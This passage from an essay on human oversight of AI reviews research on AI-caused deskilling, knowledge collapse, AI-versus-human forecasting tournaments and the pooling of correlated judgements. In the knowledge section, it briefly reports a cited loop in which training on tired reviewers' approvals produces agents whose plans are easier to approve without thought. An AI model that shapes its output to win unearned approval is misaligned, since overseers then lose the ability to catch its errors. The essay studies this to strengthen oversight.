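The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned who could use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year, and none knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas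 behind the library.

Anthropic's summary reports an average quiz score of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI (p = 0.01), although its chart shows about 65% for the latter. The difference in scores is 0.738 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

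The largest difference was on the debugging questions, which is worrying for oversight because debugging means finding out why code fails. A likely reason, according to The Decoder, is that people without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio and apparently learned the library's core concepts by fixing them. The other group avoided many of those errors by using the assistant.

Because of the random assignment, we can be fairly confident that access to AI caused the lower scores. But the quiz came straight after a short session. The AI group might have caught up or fallen further behind after a month of using Trio at work.

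Some people in the AI group learned well, particularly those who asked the assistant about concepts instead of having it write everything. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these ways of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants practised with AI help available on request, and took tests without AI before and after. They tended to improve less when the help replaced their own reasoning. The first test helps account for differences in starting ability, but people still chose when to ask for help, and those who were struggling would have had more reason to ask.

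*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a version designed to give hints but not the answer, or without AI. Compared with practising without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hinting version. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hinting version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the group without AI.

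A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were working. Large datasets of AI use have the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they contain millions of observations but no measure of what people learned, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are far too few for a firm conclusion, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the software marks growths on the screen, which shows trainees examples while they still do the examination themselves. Trainees have much less to do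 when a coding assistant writes the whole program for them.

### The dispute over essay writing

Some researchers make the broader claim that using AI weakens thinking in general. The most famous study cited for this is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites this as initial evidence that the harm from relying on AI can be measured in the brain.

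In 2026, Stankovic and colleagues published a comment criticising the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. A simpler problem is that people who write less of an essay themselves would be expected to show less of the brain activity that goes with writing, whether or not ChatGPT does them lasting harm. To test for lasting harm, the researchers had to have ChatGPT users write without it, and only 18 people returned for that session.

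*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them about AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review looked only for harm, so it can't show whether harm is typical. As a reason for caution, it cites earlier claims that the mere presence of a smartphone reduces people's mental capacity. Later meta-analyses often found an effect indistinguishable from zero.

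Whether a particular reviewer can still find a particular kind of error matters more for oversight than whether AI makes people think worse in general. It is also much easier to test.

### Knowledge that other people rely on

People who work out a problem for themselves often leave something useful behind, such as a bug report or an answer on a public forum. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI advice makes this effort less worthwhile. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and effort produces some of each. An AI that gives advice tailored to the situation lets people skip the effort, so they also stop adding to the general knowledge.

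The decline could reinforce itself. Suppose that 100 engineers each add one note a year to a shared library on how an AI system fails, and that a tenth of the notes go out of date each year. The library settles at 1,000 notes, because at that size 100 notes go out of date each year and 100 are added. If half of the engineers start relying on AI advice and stop investigating failures, the library shrinks towards 500. Investigating a failure then becomes harder because there is less earlier work to build on, so more engineers stop. If only 25 continue, the library shrinks further, towards 250.

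In the model, a complete collapse is possible if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort in response. Each person still acts sensibly, because the advice is good and the loss falls mostly on others. More accurate advice can therefore leave everyone worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that general knowledge comes from human effort, but AI already produces some of it. For example, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study of AI safety research found training methods that others can use. The model also assumes that people ignore how their effort benefits others, but an employer can pay engineers to write the notes. The model shows how a collapse could happen, but it includes no data showing that one has begun.

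Reviewers' verdicts are a similar shared resource when developers use them to train AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a loop in which tired or unskilled overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training on their approvals produces agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thinking. A reviewer who approves a bad plan bears little of the harm that this training causes.

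### Which skills a checker needs

People don't need to keep every skill that AI replaces. Most programmers can't write the machine code that their programs turn into, and they are right not to spend years learning how. Practising a skill for its own sake takes time that reviewers could better spend learning something else.

A reasonable way to test whether a skill is worth keeping is to see whether people who have it catch serious AI errors that people without it miss. An employer could give both groups the same work with known errors in it, along with every other available tool, such as search engines, calculators and automatic tests. If the skilled group finds no more of the serious errors, the employer can stop maintaining the skill. Debugging would probably pass this test, but remembering the exact names of functions in Trio, a Python library, would probably fail because anyone can look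 them up.

The comparison uses known errors, so it may undervalue a skill that would reveal a new kind of error. It also works best for fairly narrow skills, because it would be hard to find two groups of reviewers who differed only in their understanding of medicine.

Whether a skilled person has to be on hand also depends on how quickly someone must act. Bainbridge points out that if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the shutdown can be automatic, and nobody has to be ready to run the process by hand. A coding agent can usually wait while a company finds an expert, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, so someone on board needs the skill. If a failure unfolds within seconds, people are too slow however skilled they are. For such cases, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, or not building the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of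 failure were unacceptable.

Not every reviewer needs to have a skill, even when the skill is necessary. A hospital may need only a few people who can read scans unaided, provided the others know when to call them. But those few need enough practice to stay good, and a hospital that spreads its unaided work across a large staff may leave everyone with too little.

### Unaided practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly proposes that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without help, but it doesn't test the proposal.

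The simplest approach, regular work without AI, may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors in the Polish study already worked without AI on randomly chosen days, and they did worse on those days. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work didn't prevent it.

Unaided work can also harm the patients it is meant to protect. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a growth in 31.9% of examinations before they had used AI and in 39.5% with it, so working unaided might mean missing growths in about eight more patients per hundred examinations. Having the software check the recording of an unaided examination before the patient leaves would protect the patient, but a doctor who expects this check may look less carefully, as the mammogram readers seem to have done.

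It is also hard to tell from ordinary work whether one person's skill has declined. To detect a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual standards (80% power at the 5% level), a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the fall and 820 from after it. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 76 each across the two periods combined. Most patients have no adenoma, so each examination provides little information about the doctor's skill. Testing the doctor on recordings with known growths would give an answer much faster.

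### Practice on known errors

Bainbridge thought knowledge depends on the chance to act and see the result, and practice on planted errors gives reviewers that chance. A company could collect real AI mistakes, mix them with correct answers, and have each reviewer work through some every month and then see the solutions. In Li and Steyvers' study, fast, direct feedback helped participants learn when to trust an AI, and reviewers rarely get such feedback from their ordinary work.

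Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Practice cases kept apart from live work avoid this, though reviewers may then try harder in practice than they do on an ordinary day. (Companies can also plant errors in live work to audit reviewers, which is a different use.)

Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, which limits what simulated practice can teach. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies on rare events that the trainer knew about but the trainee didn't. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. A reviewer who has memorised last year's list of AI mistakes could be similarly unprepared for a new model's mistakes.

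### Tools that ask before they tell

The chatbot that gave hints in Bastani and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a different design can protect learning. A code assistant could work the same way by asking a junior engineer what she thinks is causing an error before suggesting a fix. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback that made people reflect on their own thinking reduced how much work they handed to the AI. It is unknown whether they would still hand over less work a year later.

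Users may not want such tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early evidence that people like systems less when they are designed to discourage over-reliance. An engineer with a deadline will probably turn the questions off if she can, so an employer may have to reserve them for staff training.

### Protecting junior training

Junior employees have traditionally learned on the simpler tasks that AI now does well, and an employer has little immediate reason to pay a beginner to do them more slowly. The resulting shortage of skilled reviewers may take a long time to appear. If a company has 20 reviewers who learned without AI and one retires each year, most of its reviewers will still have the old skills nine years later, even if it has trained nobody properly since.

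Employers can reserve some work for learners and have an experienced person go through it with them. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that mentors matter more now that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source software. Mentoring takes up the time of the experienced people a company most wants checking AI, and a competitor may hire the trainee afterwards. A professional body that required supervised work without AI for a licence would spread that burden across employers.

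Tests without AI can reveal who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major international contests, which ban AI. One explanation is that the qualifying rounds selected people who used AI to practise more rather than less. The study is observational, and people who reach such contests are unusually able and motivated, so ordinary employees with the same habits might not do as well.

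Regular unaided tests would also give junior staff a reason to learn to do the work that the AI could do for them. Employers can most easily cut spending on these tests where the AI rarely fails, because years can pass before anyone needs the skill. Bainbridge thought the operators of such systems might need the most training, since their work gives them so little practice.

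## Forecasting as a test of what people still add

A company can only test its reviewers on cases with known answers, and somebody has to produce those answers. In forecasting, the answers come from events, so nobody has to trust a rater's label, and forecasters can't look the answers up in advance. For example, one tournament question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A person, an AI and a combination of the two could each give a probability in January, and anyone could score all three by 15 March. Forecasting is also part of oversight, because people who decide whether to release an AI model have to predict what others will do with it.

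Tests of AI forecasting are much better evidence when they use events that haven't happened yet. Asking about past events gives results sooner, but the AI must then ignore any information it has about the outcomes, and models are bad at this. Metaculus, a website on which people forecast public events, cites a paper that found a 52% gap in Brier scores (mean squared error, so lower is better) when models had to ignore such information. It also describes an early claim that an AI had beaten a human crowd on 177 past questions, which an informal check on other questions failed to reproduce.

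### How the tournaments work

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a documented record as one of the most accurate forecasters in tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

ForecastBench asks AI systems for the probability of yes-or-no events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes its two kinds of question. Dataset questions come automatically from regularly updated records, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Developers may give their systems search tools, extra data and several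 models. The top system in July, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn them into a final probability.

The human baseline on ForecastBench is the median forecast of superforecasters who took part in a single round in 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. An AI that scores 0.08 on easy questions has done worse than a person who scores 0.08 on hard ones, and the institute has to estimate how much worse.

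Metaculus' tournament series, FutureEval, avoids this problem by giving people and AI the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots (automated forecasters) answer 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, then combined those bots' forecasts on the other 99. Picking them on separate questions matters because, with 173 bots, some would rank near the top on any set of questions by luck.

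On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If an event happens after the Pros gave it 75% and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, in which hundreds of people and bots compete for a season. It has about fifty questions, such as who would win the coming elections in Nepal, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting.

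### How the gap closed

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each season that had both.

| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
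| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. Metaculus did not compare bots with Pros in the second half of 2025, so it is unclear when most of the improvement happened.

The Pros still looked better as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, though only four did in summer. The best single bot in spring would have scored −4.51 against the Pros' combined forecast, so the bots came close partly because Metaculus pooled their forecasts. The Pros also did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

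Superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench shrank over the same period. In October 2025 they scored 0.081 and the best AI, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives figures of roughly 0.039 and 0.059 for market questions in spring 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably reached parity. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (one-sided p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

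A study can fail to find a difference even when one exists, and the institute gives several warnings about the results. The 95% confidence intervals of many systems overlap substantially, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable every month, and rankings can change as more events happen. Earlier in the year, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but three of them had dropped below by April. The institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would give newer systems a more recent baseline.

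People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%. Luck has a large effect on who wins, because there are many entrants and few questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

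It's unclear whether AI will now pull far ahead of human forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt, without the extra tools that the best bots use, would pass the Pros by mid-2027. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of claims about superintelligence, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think these events depend so much on chance that good human forecasters are already near the limit. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to distinguish a ceiling from slow progress. Astral Codex Ten's author, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, expects a decisive answer within two years.

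### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, non-profits and companies, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of AI. Its reply to the July report, *Not So Fast* (2026), objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

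FutureEval partly answers this, because its Pros are current and Metaculus combines their forecasts. When Good Judgment wrote its reply, it could still cite Metaculus' finding that the Pros led by a large margin. By September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) was reporting that the lead had almost disappeared in the spring results. But Metaculus takes the median of ten forecasts rather than having ten people discuss them. A team that discussed each question and kept revising its answer until the event might still beat the bots, though it would cost far more than a bot.

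Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. They are all yes-or-no, and a sports database can help answer some of the market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment would prefer a variety of formats and topics chosen by real decision-makers. Other formats might not favour people, though. In spring the bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on FutureEval's 21 numeric questions and lost by 5.02 on its nine multiple-choice ones, but there were too few questions for either result to mean much.

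A more serious objection is that an AI could score well by copying prediction markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored better, but a 90% forecast would have been only 0.01 worse on the Brier score. If there had been no cut, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score of 1. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence than this one success.

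An AI that only copied market prices couldn't profit from trading on them. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, another start-up, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. These are publicised successes, and traders who lost money with AI have less reason to advertise it. Astral Codex Ten adds that a bot can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. Some of the profit may therefore come from searching quickly and widely rather than from better judgement on any one question.

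### Whether people improve an AI's forecast

Even if people and AI are equally accurate, the two together could be more accurate than either alone. According to Metaculus, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate in a 2024 trial by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues with 991 participants. But the trial didn't show that people could help an AI that already forecasts as well as the best human forecasters.

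Metaculus notes that Pros use language models too. If many of them did so in the spring and summer 2026 tournaments, the contest was partly between experts with AI and AI alone, and the experts' advantage was too small to detect. In that case, experts working without AI might have lost.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested human-AI combinations directly. They took 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, had AI models predict which project in each pair would raise more, and used these predictions to rank all 30. They then compared the rankings with those of 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. Neither crowds nor human-AI teams beat the best model.

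That result is discouraging for complementarity, but Gemini was a demanding benchmark. A company choosing a forecaster before the projects closed wouldn't have known that Gemini would come first, so a combination that came close to it could still have been a safer choice. The people were also much less accurate than Gemini, so they had little room to improve on its forecasts. A result from thirty projects in one industry doesn't establish what would happen with stronger forecasters.

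In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked which people gain from working with AI. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in groups of three. Some groups could use one of four AI models. Each group discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and each member then entered a forecast. The analysis covers 77 people, 42 of whom had AI. Ming sorted those 42 afterwards by how they had used it.

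| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone | – | 4.6 to 7.1 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat every model but not the market. The nine who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 25. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the weakest model alone.

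Among people using AI, general cognitive ability didn't predict accuracy. Those who were better at taking other people's perspectives were somewhat more accurate (r = −0.32 with error), and the nine successful users scored much higher than the others on intellectual humility and curiosity. If these differences are real, they could help an employer choose whom to pair with an AI.

There are several reasons to doubt these results. Ming calls the study a pilot and its comparisons between styles descriptive. Nine people is a very small group, and they chose their own way of using the AI. According to Ming's notes, they considered what the market might be missing, so some may have known its price, and anyone who copied the price would have scored close to 3.5. The scores also varied surprisingly little. The 95% confidence interval for people without AI was only 14.4 to 15.0, even though different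 groups answered different random sets of ten questions, and some sets should have been much harder than others. Ming is preparing a larger study that will define the styles in advance and, where possible, assign people to them.

Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study, a difference of a few people. They rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

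### Averaging two equally good forecasts

People can also add something without working with the AI, if someone averages their forecasts with the AI's. For example, a person might know more about politics and the AI more about economic data.

| Question | Outcome | Person | AI | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the minister resign? | Yes | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Will inflation exceed 3%? | Yes | 50% | 90% | 70% |
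| Will the two parties form a coalition? | No | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Will unemployment rise? | No | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The person and the AI have equal scores but make their errors on different questions, and the average beats both. If the AI were averaged with a second AI that gave identical forecasts, the score would stay at 0.13. If *D* is the mean squared difference between the two sets of forecasts, then:

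score of the average = mean of the two scores − *D*/4

Here every pair of forecasts differs by 0.4, so *D* is 0.16 and the average forecast scores 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. The formula implies that if two forecasters have equal Brier scores but sometimes disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than either. So if superforecasters and the best AI really are equally accurate, people can still improve the AI's forecasts, by an amount that depends on how much the two differ. If both score 0.08 and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging lowers the score by only 0.0025. If they typically differ by 20 points, it lowers the score by 0.01, or an eighth.

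Less accurate people have to disagree with the AI far more to be useful. A simple average beats the AI only if *D* is more than twice the gap between the two scores. Ming's participants without AI scored 0.147 and the strongest models 0.046, so *D* would have to exceed 0.202, a typical disagreement of about 45 points. Giving the people less weight would lower this threshold, but they would still have to disagree with the AI a lot.

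An organisation that wants to combine human and AI forecasts should collect the human ones before showing people the AI's, as with reviewers' verdicts. Metaculus's analysis of the 99 questions that the Pros and bots shared in spring 2026 only scored the two teams against each other. Metaculus could also average the teams' forecasts on those questions to test how much the Pros add to the bots.

### What scores can't test

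FutureEval's spring questions all resolved within about five months. Many decisions about AI depend on events much further away, and few forecasts of such events have been scored. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The first forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so people can now get forecasts on questions for which nobody would hire a team of superforecasters. But the three forecasts could all be wrong even though they agree, and nobody can score them until 2040.

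Forecasts of unprecedented events are even harder to test. The same two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. If no treaty is signed, both will get nearly perfect scores, even though one probability was more than twice the other. It would take hundreds of comparable treaties to find out which forecaster was better calibrated. The author wasn't persuaded by either number, and pointed out that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

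Decision-makers also need to know what would happen if they chose differently, such as whether a licensing rule would reduce accidents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?". Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Even if the rule is adopted, nobody can observe how many accidents there would have been without it.

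A Brier score also can't measure whether a question was worth asking. A company about to release a model might get an excellent forecast of whether it will leak customers' data, then suffer a kind of attack that nobody had asked about. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists the choice of questions among the things the benchmark leaves out. Choosing questions may not remain a human task either. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says that the most advanced models can come up with their own questions about the future. But he is describing a product his company sells, and writing a question is much easier than knowing which one matters. A company could have people and an AI each propose questions before a release, then ask its managers a year later which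 ones they were glad to have asked, but this would rely on the managers' judgement.

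## Pooling the judgement of many people

Organisations rarely rely on one person for an important judgement. Developers take the majority verdict of several raters, Metaculus takes the median of its professionals' forecasts, and some hospitals have two radiologists read each mammogram. A group can be more accurate than any of its members, but only if the members make different mistakes.

In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish the wisdom of crowds, where someone combines judgements that people made independently, from collective intelligence, where people work together and influence each other. Raters who check the same sentence separately are an example of the wisdom of crowds, while citizens who agree on a rule for a chatbot are closer to collective intelligence.

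### Why a group can beat its members

Suppose five people estimate what share of a chatbot's answers contain an error. They say 5%, 7%, 9%, 13% and 18%, and the true figure is 10%. Their estimates miss by 4 points on average, but the average of the estimates is 10.4%, which misses by only 0.4 points because the low guesses mostly cancel the high ones. If all five had read the same alarming article, they might all have guessed too high, and averaging would have helped much less.

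The formula that converts AI judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones works for people too, and it follows from how errors combine. Suppose *n* judges make errors that average zero over many cases, with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter). The errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average is then:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

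For *m* independent judges, *r* is zero and the variance is σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A hundred judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent judges. Ten of them are worth 2.7, so the other ninety add very little. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth 5.3, more than the hundred judges whose errors correlate at 0.3. A company with money for more raters may therefore gain more by recruiting different kinds of people than by recruiting more of the same kind.

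The formula assumes that the judges' estimates scatter around the truth. If every judge overestimates every case by ten points, *r* doesn't reflect the error, and adding more judges won't correct it.

### What voting did for the fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues' raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. If five raters with that accuracy made independent errors, the chance that at least three of them were right would be:

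*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² = 89.8%, where *p* = 0.751

Even three independent raters would have reached 84.5%, so voting gained far less than it could have. (The comparison is rough, because the number of ratings varied and ties counted as "inaccurate".)

Some of the shortfall arises because sentences differ in difficulty. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on half of the sentences and 55% of the time on the other half, which averages 75%. If the raters' errors on any one sentence are independent, a majority of five does as follows:

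| Sentences | One rater | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half | 95% | 99.9% |
| Hard half | 55% | 59.3% |
| All | 75% | 79.6% |

Voting hardly helps on easy sentences, because raters make few mistakes, or on hard ones, because each rater is close to guessing. In this invented example, differences in difficulty alone produce a shortfall as large as the real one. Real sentences don't divide so neatly into easy and hard, though, and raters who find the same misleading web page will also make the same mistake.

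Voting can even make accuracy worse on questions that most people get wrong. If each rater is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 16%. For such questions a company needs better-informed raters or better evidence.

Better evidence seemed to help Jain and colleagues' raters. On the hard sentences that the AI left to people, raters who saw the AI's evidence were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Voting therefore added about nine points, much more than the gain implied by the results of separate groups of unassisted raters on the same sentences. So giving everyone the same evidence doesn't seem to have made their errors more alike.

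Difficulty explains much less of the problem for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty between questions accounted for only 7% of that gap, or about 14% with a finer measure.

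Kohli also estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which suggests that people's errors were less alike. But the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct, which was bound to make a human panel look good. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, but the questions that divide people may not be the ones that confuse models.

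### How shared advice raises the correlation

If people consult the same AI before they judge, a diverse group can behave like a much smaller one. Suppose the AI is exactly as accurate as the people, and each person copies its answer on a randomly chosen fraction *a* of questions and answers the rest independently. Two people's answers are then linked only when both copy the AI, which happens on a fraction *a*² of questions, so their errors have a correlation of *a*².

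| Share of answers copied | Correlation of errors | What 100 people are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 |

Each person's accuracy is the same in every row, so a company that scored its raters individually wouldn't notice the change.

The problem can be even harder to notice when the AI is better. If five independent raters are each right 75% of the time, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. If all five copy an AI that is right 85% of the time, each rater improves by ten points, but the majority answer is right only 85% of the time. The company could have kept the 90% by collecting the raters' answers before showing them the AI's, and could then have added the AI's answer as one more vote.

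The evidence suggests that people often fail to reject an AI's wrong answers, even though they don't copy it at random. In Shi and colleagues' studies, raters assisted by an AI were right far less often than unassisted raters in the cases the AI got wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People who could consult it almost stopped saying that they didn't know. When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. Rewarding accuracy reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The paper doesn't report how far people's errors correlated, but people who abandon their own answers for the same wrong suggestion will all make the same mistake.

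Consulting several AI systems may not solve this. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people were most likely to switch to the AI's answer when all the AI advisers agreed. When the advisers disagreed, people more often kept a correct initial answer, but their decisions weren't necessarily more accurate overall. Agreement between AI systems is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the questions on which they were unanimous, whereas the figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

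A related mistake can affect even one person working with one AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap. For example, a fact-checker reads a news story and thinks a claim is true. If she becomes more confident because an AI that read the same story agrees, she has counted the story twice. In the model, this mistake can make the pair less accurate than the worker alone, and a more capable AI can make the pair worse. But people may also give an AI too little weight. In data the paper analyses, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 points even though workers gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

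### Whether AI makes people's answers more alike

Most experiments on similarity have measured ideas and writing, where similarity is easier to see than in yes-or-no verdicts. Similar ideas are a problem for oversight too, because a company that asks a hundred testers to think of ways to misuse its model gets little from the last ninety if they all have the same ideas.

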